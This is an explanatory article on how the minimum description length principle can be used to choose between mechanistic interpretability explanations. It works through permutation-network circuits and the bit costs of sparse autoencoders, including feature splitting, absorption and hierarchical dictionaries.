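# Minimum description length criteria for choosing between mechanistic explanations of neural networks

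## What does the minimum description length principle measure in an explanation of a network?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internals of a trained neural network to explain how it computes its outputs. An explanation might be that one part of the network detects a certain word and another part uses it to predict the next. Several explanations can fit the same network, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. One such rule is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which comes from statistics. Under MDL, the best hypothesis is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis itself and then the data given that hypothesis. For networks, this means that the best explanation at a given accuracy is the one that takes the fewest bits to state.

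### Two explanations of one network

A small network that several groups have studied shows why such a rule is needed. It receives two permutations of five objects and must output the permutation that results from performing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. For each neuron in the network's single hidden layer, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) amount to three lists of 120 numbers: one value for each possible left input, one for each right input, and one for each answer. On a given input, the neuron adds its left and right values and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation. The network then uses the activations and the third lists to score every candidate answer.

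In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded that this network works with representations, which write permutations as matrices so that combining two permutations becomes multiplying two matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same set-up and concluded instead that the neurons work with cosets, which are classes of permutations such as the 24 that send the first object to the fifth place. On their account, a neuron's left and right values cancel when the product belongs to its class, and 25 such classes are enough to single out any permutation.

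Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 such networks for *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, and every one had both the weight pattern behind the representation account and the pattern behind the coset account. Stander and colleagues had intervened on the network's internals and found results that agreed with the coset account. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not hold, the results still agreed with it, so the experiments did not settle which account was right. Wu and colleagues also observed that interventions test an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches the network, but do not separately measure its simplicity.

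Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) open *Evaluating Explanations* with this dispute and ask which of two competing explanations one should prefer. Simplicity is one of the virtues they propose, and they point out that different measures of it can rank explanations differently. MDL measures simplicity by the number of bits needed to state an explanation. Other measures count the entities it posits or use the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

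A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation that someone proposes as the explanation of one behaviour. The permutation network contains a very simple one, which tracks whether a permutation is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to build. The product of two permutations is odd exactly when one is odd and the other even. One neuron has +1 in its left list for even permutations and −1 for odd ones, and the reverse in its right list. An even left input and an odd right input give a total of 2, so the neuron is active. An odd left input and an even right input give −2, which ReLU turns into zero, and two inputs of the same parity add up to zero. A second neuron, with the signs reversed, is active when the left input is odd and the right one even. Ablation means removing or weakening a part to see whether the output changes. Ablating the second neuron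 makes the circuit's output wrong in that case and has no effect on other inputs.

The useful units in a language model may not be individual neurons, so researchers often look for features, which are directions in activation space that ideally each represent one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few such directions from a learned dictionary. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites an SAE for the language model GPT-2 with a dictionary of 25,000 features and an L0 of 65.

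### The two-part code

The principle goes back to Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*. Rissanen noted that the number of digits it takes to write down a series of observations depends on the model one assumes to have generated them, and proposed choosing the model that makes this number smallest. The standard formulation, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, sets out, is a message in two parts. For a hypothesis M and data D, one minimises

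L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data with the hypothesis in hand. An elaborate hypothesis has a large first term and usually a small second one.

The second term depends on a correspondence between probabilities and code lengths. Short codewords are scarce, since only two strings have one bit and only four have two. If no codeword may be the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends, then giving one outcome a short codeword means the others need longer ones. The average code length is shortest when an outcome of probability p has a codeword of −log₂ p bits, which is its Shannon code length. This minimum average is the entropy.

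In the parity circuit, for example, neither neuron is active for half of all pairs of permutations, and each neuron is active alone for a quarter of them. The Shannon lengths of these three outcomes are 1, 2 and 2 bits, which the codewords 0, 10 and 11 achieve. The average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits per input, compared with 2 bits for a code that gives all three outcomes the same length.

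One of Grünwald's examples shows both parts of the message. It uses a string of 10,000 binary digits, about a fifth of which are ones. Encoding the string as flips of a fair coin takes 10,000 bits. Suppose the string has exactly 2,000 ones, and the hypothesis is a coin that gives a one with probability 1/5. Each one then takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits and each zero takes 0.32 bits, for a total of about 7,219. Stating the hypothesis requires giving the number of ones, between 0 and 10,000, which takes another 13.3 bits. The total is about 7,233 bits, well below the fair coin's 10,000. A hypothesis that simply listed the string would take 10,000 bits to state and leave nothing more to encode. With only ten digits and two ones, the biased coin takes 3.5 + 7.2 = 10.7 bits, more than the fair coin's 10. The proportion of ones is the same in the short string, but the biased coin saves only 2.8 bits in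 encoding the digits, less than the 3.5 bits needed to state the hypothesis.

Grünwald notes that there is essentially one reasonable code for the data, the Shannon code for the given hypothesis, but no such natural code for the hypothesis itself, which can be long in one code and short in another. He adds that for many kinds of model, any code fixed in advance will still pick out the true source once there are enough data. More refined forms of MDL encode the data with a whole family of hypotheses at once, which avoids having to encode a single hypothesis. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) updates that theory. Neither remedy transfers easily to interpretability, because a fixed set of weights does not grow like a sample, and an explanation has to be stated for anyone to read it.

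Grünwald also denies that MDL assumes simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. In the tutorial, he describes preferring short hypotheses as a strategy for learning from limited data, which can work well even when the source of the data is very complex. The statistical theory does not guarantee that MDL will identify what a network really computes.

### When the network takes the place of the data

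In most machine-learning uses of MDL, the network is the hypothesis. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a sender transmits the network's parameters and then the labels of a dataset, encoded with the network's help. A good network makes the whole message short. In interpretability, the explanation is the hypothesis, and the network, or something about it, is the data.

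This changes the meaning of the second term. In statistics the leftover bits stand for noise, the part of the observations that the hypothesis cannot predict. A researcher who studies a trained network has every weight on disk and can run it on any input, so there is no measurement noise to allow for. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, conclude that one can pull the two terms apart. They read L(M) as the complexity of the explanation and L(D|M) as the cost of correcting it until it matches the network. They then put a limit on the mismatch and minimise complexity alone:

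minimise L(E) subject to d(N, E) ≤ ε.

Here E is the explanation, N is the network, d measures the difference between them, and ε is the tolerance, the largest error an explanation can have and still be compared on length. Ayonrinde and colleagues define the minimum description length of an SAE in the same way, as the smallest number of bits among SAEs whose loss is below ε.

The parity circuit shows how the tolerance affects description length. Its two neurons have six lists of 120 numbers in total, which take 5,760 bits to print at 8 bits a number. The pattern behind them takes only 168 bits, with one bit per permutation to mark it as even or odd and one 8-bit scale factor per list. Trained weights only approximate such a pattern. If each of the 720 numbers needs a 3-bit correction, an exact description takes 168 + 2,160 = 2,328 bits, most of which record small irregularities from training.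 A tolerance wide enough to ignore these irregularities reduces the length to 168 bits. If the tolerance is so wide that the explanation may get parity wrong, the length falls to zero because the explanation can omit the circuit.

Plotting the shortest length against the permitted error gives a rate-distortion curve. The term comes from Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression, where the rate is the number of bits sent and the distortion is the error in what is received. Shannon's theory uses averages over a source that emits many messages, so it is not well suited to a single trained network. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi use a version for single objects, which measures the length of the shortest program that produces something within a given distortion of the object. No program can compute that length in general, so they used the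 output size of ordinary compression software instead. This gives only an upper bound, which they warn can be far too high. Similarly, if the best known explanation of a network is long, a shorter one may still exist.

Their theory also suggests how much error to allow. As a description is given more bits, it first captures structure and later begins to record patternless details, so the natural place to stop is where it has captured all the structure. Finding that point exactly requires the same uncomputable lengths. Gauderis and colleagues let the user choose the threshold, the measure of difference, and the inputs on which to apply it. An explanation can stay within tolerance on ordinary text but fail when someone intervenes on the network's internals, so the choice of inputs matters as much as the value of ε.

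### What the bits describe

The formula does not specify what N stands for. In current work it can be the network's activations, the parts of the network that matter on each input, or the network's input-output behaviour.

SAEs describe activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. For each input, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits, once, the decoder that reconstructs the approximate activations from this list. (The next section covers how many bits the decoder takes.) For the parity circuit, the list takes 1.5 bits per input. The friend learns from it that the first neuron has the value 2, but not how the neuron computed that value.

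A description of which parts of a network are in use also has to describe the parts themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Its method splits the weights into parameter components, which are vectors in the space of all weights that add up to the original network, and looks for a set in which each input needs only a few simple components. If ablating a component doesn't change the output on some input, the description of that input can omit it. In the later method of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the description consists of the pieces themselves and the indices of those that matter on each input.

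A description of a network's behaviour can be much shorter than a description of its mechanism. The permutation networks that Stander and colleagues analysed answer every test question correctly, so "combine the two permutations" completely describes their answers. The same description fits any other network that has mastered the task, whether it uses representations, cosets or a lookup table. An explanation that matches only the outputs has behavioural faithfulness. Choosing between representations and cosets requires an explanation that matches the network's internal steps. This property is mechanistic faithfulness, which Gauderis and colleagues call explanatory faithfulness.

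Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of a network's computation, meaning the nonlinear steps that lead from input to output. They call the description length of the parameters in use "merely a proxy measure" for this, and say that nobody yet has a principled, general way to measure how simple the computation in a piece of a network is. Two pieces can take the same number of bits to write down even when one performs a much more complicated computation.

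A length in bits is therefore meaningful only once the target, the tolerance and the code are fixed. Simple arithmetic can then help even with the dispute over the permutation network. Suppose the target is one neuron's list of 120 left-hand values, the tolerance allows small deviations, and the code uses 8 bits per number and treats the mathematics of permutations as common knowledge. Printing the list takes 960 bits. On the representation account, the list is a weighted sum of the entries in one representation's matrices. There are seven basic representations to choose from, and a four-dimensional one has 16 entries, so the description takes log₂ 7 + 16 × 8, or about 131 bits. On the coset account, the description specifies one of the 156 subgroups that generate cosets, whether the cosets are left or right, and a value for each of, say, five classes, which takes about 48 bits. Wu and colleagues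 found both patterns in the same neurons. In this case, imposing both leaves only four free numbers, and the combined description takes about 43 bits, the shortest of the four.

That ranking depends on the code as well as the network. If the reader knows no group theory, the representation account must include 120 matrices of 16 entries each, or 15,360 bits, before describing any neurons, while the coset account needs only a class label for each permutation, about 279 bits. (A well-known theorem shows that the choice of programming language can change such lengths by at most a constant, but for short descriptions that constant can determine which is shorter.) The ranking also depends on what is being described. A single list leaves out how a neuron's left, right and answer values fit together and how the neurons combine, and Wu and colleagues found both of the earlier explanations incomplete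 in these respects.

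## How many bits does a sparse autoencoder's explanation cost?

Researchers usually compare SAEs on reconstruction error and L0. At equal error, the SAE with fewer active features counts as the better explanation. This rule favours ever larger dictionaries. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate entry for every activation in the dataset. One feature is then active on each input and the reconstruction is perfect, but the explanation is only a copy of the data.

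Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed counting bits instead, because naming a feature takes more bits when there are more features to choose from. Ramirez and Sapiro had already used MDL to select sparse descriptions of signals such as images in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011). Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the idea to SAEs, treating them as explanations of neural activations.

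### The message and its length

The message to the friend consists of the lists of active features and the decoder, so its total length is

DL = |z| + |Dec|,

where z stands for the lists, Dec for the decoder, and the bars for a number of bits. For the list that belongs to one input, Ayonrinde and colleagues give an upper bound:

DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D).

D is the number of features in the dictionary, so log₂ D bits can identify any one of them. B is the number of bits that record how strongly a feature is active. With a dictionary of 8 features and 4-bit strengths, each active feature takes 3 + 4 = 7 bits, and an input with two active features needs 14. Inactive features add no bits, because the receiver sets any unlisted feature to zero.

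### Independent additivity

A short message can still be unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement that they call independent additivity. If z is made up of separate feature activations z₁, z₂ and so on, and e(z) is the explanation of z, then

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Someone who understands each feature separately then also understands any combination of them. The meaning of "adding" depends on the kind of explanation. Activations add as vectors, while descriptions in words are joined into a longer description, as in the paper's example of a "big blue bouncy ball".

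The requirement is meant to keep explanations within what people can check. People interpret features one at a time, either by looking at the inputs that activate a feature or by changing the feature and watching the output. If the meaning of each feature depended on the others, a reader of a 25,000-feature dictionary would have to check about 312 million pairs, before considering larger groups.

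Independent additivity also determines how to count the bits. Each feature is encoded separately, and the length of a list is the sum of its features' lengths, although codes that exploit dependencies between features can be shorter. Independent additivity also excludes decoders that combine features nonlinearly, however few bits they might need. The proposal is therefore to choose the shortest explanation within a class that people might be able to understand.

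A linear decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and sums the results, meets the requirement for vectors but does not guarantee that the features' meanings add up. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat a network's raw activations as an additive code when they count bits, but elsewhere describe them as too entangled to interpret. Both statements can be true, since the individual numbers add up to the activation vector even if no single number means anything. A bit count cannot detect this failure, so researchers still have to test whether each feature makes sense on its own.

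### The GPT-2 figures

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the bound with the GPT-2 SAE mentioned earlier (L0 = 65, D = 25,000). It describes layer 8, where the network represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 768 numbers. Ayonrinde and colleagues take B = 7, which is 8-bit precision without the sign, since the SAE's activations are never negative. Naming a feature takes log₂ 25,000 = 14.6 bits, so the list for one token takes

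65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits.

Sending the 768 numbers directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits, or 6,144 with a sign bit, since raw activations can be negative. The SAE therefore passes a basic test from *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010), which requires a useful model to produce codes shorter than a trivial description of the data.

The 1,405-bit bound is loose because it includes the order in which the features are listed, which doesn't matter because the decoder adds them up. Of those bits, 950 name the 65 features and 455 record their strengths. The features can be listed in 65! orders, so an efficient code saves log₂ 65! ≈ 302 bits and needs only about 1,103 bits per token.

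For the sparse extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so D = 50,257¹²⁸ and log₂ D = 128 × 15.6 = 1,999 bits. They report a cost of 13,993 bits per token. That number appears to come from multiplying B by log₂ D, since 7 × 1,999 = 13,993, whereas their formula adds the two. With L0 = 1, the correct result is

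1 × (7 + 1,999) = 2,006 bits.

The SAE still has the shortest code, but its advantage over the sparse extreme falls from a factor of 10 to 1.4. The sparse extreme also moves from last place to second, ahead of the raw activations.

The comparison has another problem, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge but call slight. The SAE preserves only 93% of the variance in the activations, while they treat the other two descriptions as lossless. Shannon's theory gives the minimum number of bits the raw activations would need if a similar loss were allowed. For a normally distributed number with variance σ² and a permitted squared error δ, the minimum is ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits. Allowing an error of 7% of the variance gives ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits per number, or about 1,473 bits for all 768.

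Independent normal numbers with equal variances take the most bits to encode, so an ideal code for the real activations would need no more than this. Most of the gap between 5,376 and 1,405 bits therefore comes from the difference in permitted error. At equal error, the SAE may save few or no bits over an ideal code for the raw numbers, although such a code would not give a reader separate features to interpret.

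### What the dictionary costs

The sparse extreme seems to need so many bits only because its dictionary covers every possible sequence, about 10⁶⁰² of them. No dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of these. jbloom's *GPT2 Small SAEs* reports training the SAE on 300 million tokens. If a dictionary had one entry for each token in a dataset of that size, naming an entry would take log₂ 300,000,000 = 28.2 bits, and the code would use about 35 bits per token. By the formula, this lookup table is 40 times better than the real SAE.

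The formula omits the bits needed to describe the decoder, and counting them rules out the lookup table. Each dictionary entry is a vector of 768 numbers, which takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits per number. The lookup table has as many entries as tokens, so its dictionary adds 5,376 bits per token. The real SAE has 25,000 entries, which take 134 million bits in total, or 0.45 bits per token over 300 million tokens.

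| Description of 300 million activations | Code (bits per token) | Dictionary (bits per token) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 features | 1,405 | 0.45 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 5,376 | none | 5,376 |
| One dictionary entry per token | 35 | 5,376 | 5,411 |

With the dictionary included, the lookup table is slightly worse than sending the activations directly.

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the decoder because its size stays fixed while the lists grow with the dataset. This is correct for a given SAE. If the dictionary has D entries of d numbers each, stored at b bits per number, and the dataset has N tokens, the decoder adds D × d × b / N bits per token, which approaches zero as N grows. For the GPT-2 SAE, the decoder takes as many bits as the lists at about 96,000 tokens, and 1% as many at about 10 million.

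But a search over dictionary sizes can let D grow along with N, and then the term does not shrink. The decoder can be safely dropped only when the candidates' dictionaries differ in size, measured in bits, by much less than their code lengths do. For example, doubling the GPT-2 dictionary to 50,000 features adds 0.45 bits per token for the extra entries and one bit for each active feature. The larger dictionary must therefore reduce L0 from 65 to about 62 at the same error to offset the added bits. The extra entries hardly affect this result, so the decoder can be ignored in this case.

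The bits used to specify a feature matter more when the feature is rarely active. A GPT-2 feature of average frequency is active on 780,000 of the 300 million tokens, so its 5,376 bits come to less than a hundredth of a bit per use. A feature that is active on only 100 tokens has to save 54 bits per use to be worth including. An SAE with many such rare features can look efficient when only its lists are counted.

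Some methods penalize dictionary entries during training. The objective in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalizes reconstruction error and the coefficients on each input. It also adds a penalty for each dictionary entry, equal to the entry's largest coefficient on any input, so an unused entry adds no penalty. These penalties are proxies for code lengths, not counts of bits.

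### The selection procedure and the test on digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues turn their proposal into a procedure with five steps:

1. Set a tolerance for the loss. This can be the reconstruction error, or the language model's own prediction loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations. For small datasets, measure reconstruction loss on held-out test data.
2. Train a set of SAEs with different dictionary sizes and values of L0 that all stay within the tolerance.
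3. Find the precision that the feature activations need, by rounding them more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance.
4. Calculate the description length from the rounded activations.
5. Choose the SAE with the shortest description.

Step 4 replaces the simple bound with entropy. For each feature, the probability p of each rounded value, including zero, is the fraction of the time that value occurs. The description length is the sum of −p log₂ p over all values and features. If every feature in the GPT-2 SAE were active equally often, this would give at most about 1,107 bits per token, close to the 1,103 bits for an unordered list. Real features differ in frequency, which lowers the total further. The procedure also avoids the unequal comparison in the GPT-2 example, because all the candidates meet the same tolerance.

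The experiment tested the procedure on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, using BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of inputs and set the rest to zero. Most of the SAEs trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data, until the test error settled, and training stopped early if an SAE began to overfit. The tolerance was a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding each active value to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001, roughly as much as it already varied between SAEs.

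SAEs with narrow dictionaries and high L0 had features that looked like small fragments of digits or, in the densest cases, like the diffuse patterns that principal component analysis produces. Their description length rose in proportion to L0 because most of the bits encoded the strengths of the many active features. SAEs with wide dictionaries and low L0 had features that resembled whole digits from the dataset. Few of these features were active at once, but specifying which ones took many bits. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

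The experiment shows that description length can have a minimum at a moderate dictionary size, whereas choosing by L0 alone would keep leading to larger dictionaries. It also shows that the features at this minimum can be ones that people recognise. Digits are useful for showing this because we know people write them in strokes, but nobody has a comparable list of the correct features for a language model.

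The test is limited evidence about neural networks. The SAEs described images, so the strokes could not explain any network's computation. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features from a sample and report results for only one tolerance. A stricter or looser tolerance could move the minimum.

Their calculation also omits the dictionary, which matters more here than for GPT-2 because the dataset is small. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. At 5 bits a number, every thousand features add 784 × 5 × 1,000 / 60,000 = 65 bits per image, about as much as four active features. Including these bits would penalise the widest dictionaries most, so the whole-digit SAEs would look even worse and the minimum might move towards smaller dictionaries.

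### Tests on larger networks

No published study appears to have run the full procedure on a language model's activations. In the closest later test, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measured description lengths for DINOv3, a vision model whose final layer represents each image patch by 768 numbers. It compared SAEs with dictionaries that group directions into blocks. Each block is active or inactive as a whole, so one concept can occupy a plane or a larger subspace. An SAE is the special case in which each block has a single direction.

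For G blocks of which k are active, their description length per patch is

log₂ C(G, k) + code + residual + dictionary / N,

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G. The code term covers the coordinates within the active blocks, and the residual term covers what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, down to the permitted error. This formula includes both of the costs missing from the simple bound. For the dictionary, Fel and colleagues charge ½ log₂ N bits per free parameter. On the GPT-2 SAE with 300 million tokens, their rule would give about 0.9 bits per token instead of 0.45, which is still negligible.

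They chose the tolerance by rounding the activations more and more coarsely and checking how well simple classifiers could still use them. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected when the rounded activations kept 80% of the variance, while depth estimation required about 90%.

Grouping directions into blocks saves bits because one index identifies every direction in a block. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing those 48 directions individually from 24,576 would take 497 bits. Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries of three types. For the type with perpendicular directions inside each block, the description was shortest at two to four directions per block, and it was shorter than the SAE's at every dictionary size and level of sparsity.

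The evidence for the other types is less clear. For one, the best block size ranged from one to three, and a block size of one is an SAE. The comparisons also fix the number of blocks, so a dictionary with three directions per block has three times as many directions as the SAE, and some of the improvement may come from these extra directions. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and rely only on the general direction of the result.

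Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that counting bits solves three problems for language models: unwanted feature splitting, the choice of dictionary size, and the lack of a unique explanation. The evidence for this is thin. The first claim is supported by a toy model and the second by the experiment on digits. On the third, *Standard SAEs might be incoherent* gives an example from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma language models, in which two explanations of the same activations have equal L0 and equal error. The post suggests using description length to choose between them. This works when the bit counts differ, but the definition allows two explanations to have the same length.

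Shorter codes may not give features that each represent one concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) studies this in a toy model where concepts are perpendicular directions that are either present or absent. It measures length by L0 and assumes the sender and receiver already share the decoder, so the decoder adds nothing to the length.

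Suppose text contains three concepts, law, Latin and football, but the dictionary has room for only two features. It could have one feature for Latin and another for football, which leaves out law, or it could combine law and Latin in one feature and use the other for football. In this model, the dictionary with the combined feature has lower error whenever Latin occurs with law more often than without it. Counting bits doesn't remove the advantage of combining features, because naming one combined feature takes fewer bits than naming two separate ones.

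Mencattini and colleagues also examined existing SAEs for Gemma. They reasoned that if tighter limits on L0 and error force features to mix concepts, a good measure of mixing should rise as the limits tighten. They tested nine common interpretability scores on pairs of SAEs in which one was better on L0 or error and no worse on the other. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features, the score based on a language model's judgement of the features contradicted this prediction in 89% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The best score still contradicted it in 35%.

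These failures do not necessarily mean the scores are flawed. The theorem behind the test applies to the best possible SAE under each limit, but the test compares trained SAEs, which may fall short of the best.

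## When does counting bits favour different features from counting active features?

Researchers usually train SAEs to keep reconstruction error low while limiting how active the features are. An L0 penalty counts the active features, an L1 penalty adds up their strengths, and a top-k rule keeps only the k strongest features on each input. All of these reward an SAE for merging features that occur together. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions, A and B, each with strength 1. With one feature for each direction, L0 is 2 and the strengths add up to 2. A single feature that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an L0 of 1 and a strength of √2 (about 1.41). Under a top-k rule, merging frees one of the k places, which the SAE can use to reduce its error elsewhere.

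If A and B also occur separately, the merged feature needs an additional dictionary entry. None of these training rules penalises that extra entry, so they favour ever wider dictionaries, which have room for more combinations. A bit count also includes the bits needed to specify which features are active, and it sometimes favours a different dictionary.

### Splitting a pair of features

As a dictionary grows, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for punctuation marks may split into features for commas, full stops and question marks. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out that the general concept may then be missing from the dictionary even though the language model uses it. Some splits draw a useful new distinction, but Ayonrinde and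 colleagues give an example of an unhelpful one, in which an SAE learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

In a toy model used to compare counting bits with counting active features, two concepts, A and B, are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B, and both are active when both concepts are present. The split dictionary has one feature for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both together, so no two are ever active at once. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Splitting always lowers L0, the average number of active features, by the probability that A and B occur together.

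The bit count depends on how often that happens. Reporting whether a feature with probability p is active takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input. If A and B are each present 10% of the time, the two separate features take 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits. If the concepts are also independent, they occur together 1% of the time and each occurs alone 9% of the time. The split features then take 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.873 + 0.081 = 0.954 bits, so splitting makes the description longer. If A and B instead occur together 8% of the time and each occurs alone 2% of the time, the split features take only 2 × H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685 bits.

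| A and B occur together | L0, separate | L0, split | Bits, separate | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

In general, if q is the probability that both concepts are present, splitting saves bits when

H(p_A − q) + H(p_B − q) + H(q) < H(p_A) + H(p_B).

For two concepts that are each present 10% of the time, the balance tips at a q of about 2.5%, which is two and a half times the rate expected by chance. The code reports each feature separately, so it cannot use the fact that B is likely when A is present. A dedicated feature for the pair makes up for this. (A code that reports all the features jointly gives both dictionaries the same length, as a later section explains.)

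The toy model leaves out feature strengths, and including them can reverse the result for independent concepts. For these concepts, splitting adds 0.016 bits per input, but on 1% of inputs the SAE sends one strength instead of two. Splitting therefore gives the shorter description if each strength takes 2 bits or more. This holds only if the strengths of A and B are always in the same proportion, because a single number cannot record two values that vary independently.

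Bricken, Batson and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried using a bit count to find the right number of features. In a short note for *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, they proposed defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". They wrote the activations as the product of two matrices, one with the feature strengths on each input and the other with the dictionary. They then fitted a 100-bin histogram to the entries of each matrix and used the histograms to calculate the total information in both. Unlike the later formula for SAEs, this measure includes the dictionary.

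They tested the measure on synthetic data made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. The plot of error against total information had a "bounce" at the dictionary size that matched the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that size also gave the best trade-off between error and information. They compared these results to preliminary experiments that a colleague might describe at a lab meeting, and said that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that "real features" exist. Ayonrinde and colleagues liken this bounce to the minimum in their own experiment on handwritten digits, which did not involve a network's activations.

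### Animals, birds and absorption

Concepts often form a hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, so a feature for animals should be active whenever a feature for birds is. An SAE can lower its L0 by using one feature for birds and another for all other animals. The direction of the bird feature then has to include the animal direction.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. The general feature looks as if it represents a whole concept, but it fails to respond in some cases where a narrower feature responds instead. They reproduced the effect with four synthetic concepts and an SAE with four features. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that one concept, present on 5% of inputs, could occur only with another, present on 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped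 responding whenever the rarer one was present, and the direction of the rarer concept's feature became the sum of the two concepts' directions.

If "bird" is active 5% of the time and "other animal" 20%, encoding them separately takes H(0.05) + H(0.20) = 1.008 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose first sending whether "animal" is active, and sending whether "bird" is active only if it is. A fifth of the animals are birds, so this takes H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.2) = 0.992 bits.

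| Features | Code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, bird | each reported separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| Other animal, bird | each reported separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Animal, bird | bird reported only if animal is active | 0.30 | 0.992 |

The hierarchical code always takes fewer bits than the code for "bird" and "other animal", although here it saves less than 2%. There are three possible outcomes (bird, other animal, neither), and the hierarchical code reaches their entropy, which is the minimum. Reporting "bird" and "other animal" separately wastes bits because the presence of one already rules out the other. The hierarchical code also always has a higher L0, because a bird activates two features. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give this L0 as the probability of an animal plus the probability that an animal is a bird, which would be 0.45. The second term should be the overall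 probability of a bird, which gives 0.30.)

The first and third rows of the table have the same features, so the saving comes entirely from the code. The procedure for choosing an SAE by description length adds up the entropy of each feature separately, as in the first two rows, so it would choose the dictionary with absorption over the one with a complete animal feature. The same holds whenever the general concept is present on at most half of the inputs. Counting bits discourages absorption only if the code uses the hierarchy.

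Even then, the hierarchical code can easily lose its advantage if "bird" needs its own strength in addition to that of "animal". The code then sends an extra number on 5% of inputs, and the saving of 0.017 bits disappears once that number takes more than about a third of a bit.

Absorption is common in SAEs for language models. Chanin and colleagues tested whether Gemma Scope SAEs had features for the first letter of a word. One SAE had a feature that was active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. The "short" feature pointed only weakly in the S direction, but it was about five times as strong on that token as the S feature was on others, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. That effect vanished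 when they first removed the S direction from the feature.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it doesn't count cases where several narrow features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature is only weakened.

### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

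Several groups have built hierarchies into SAEs, usually to prevent splitting and absorption rather than to save bits. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) did so in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* because standard SAEs ignore the relationships between concepts, and they reported better reconstruction.

Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs contain a series of nested dictionaries. The largest SAE used its first 2,048 features as one dictionary, its first 6,144 as the next, and so on up to 65,536. Training penalises the reconstruction error of each dictionary separately. The first features have to reconstruct the activations without help from the later ones, so they cannot leave gaps for narrower features to fill.

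Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with BatchTopK SAEs. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one feature per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

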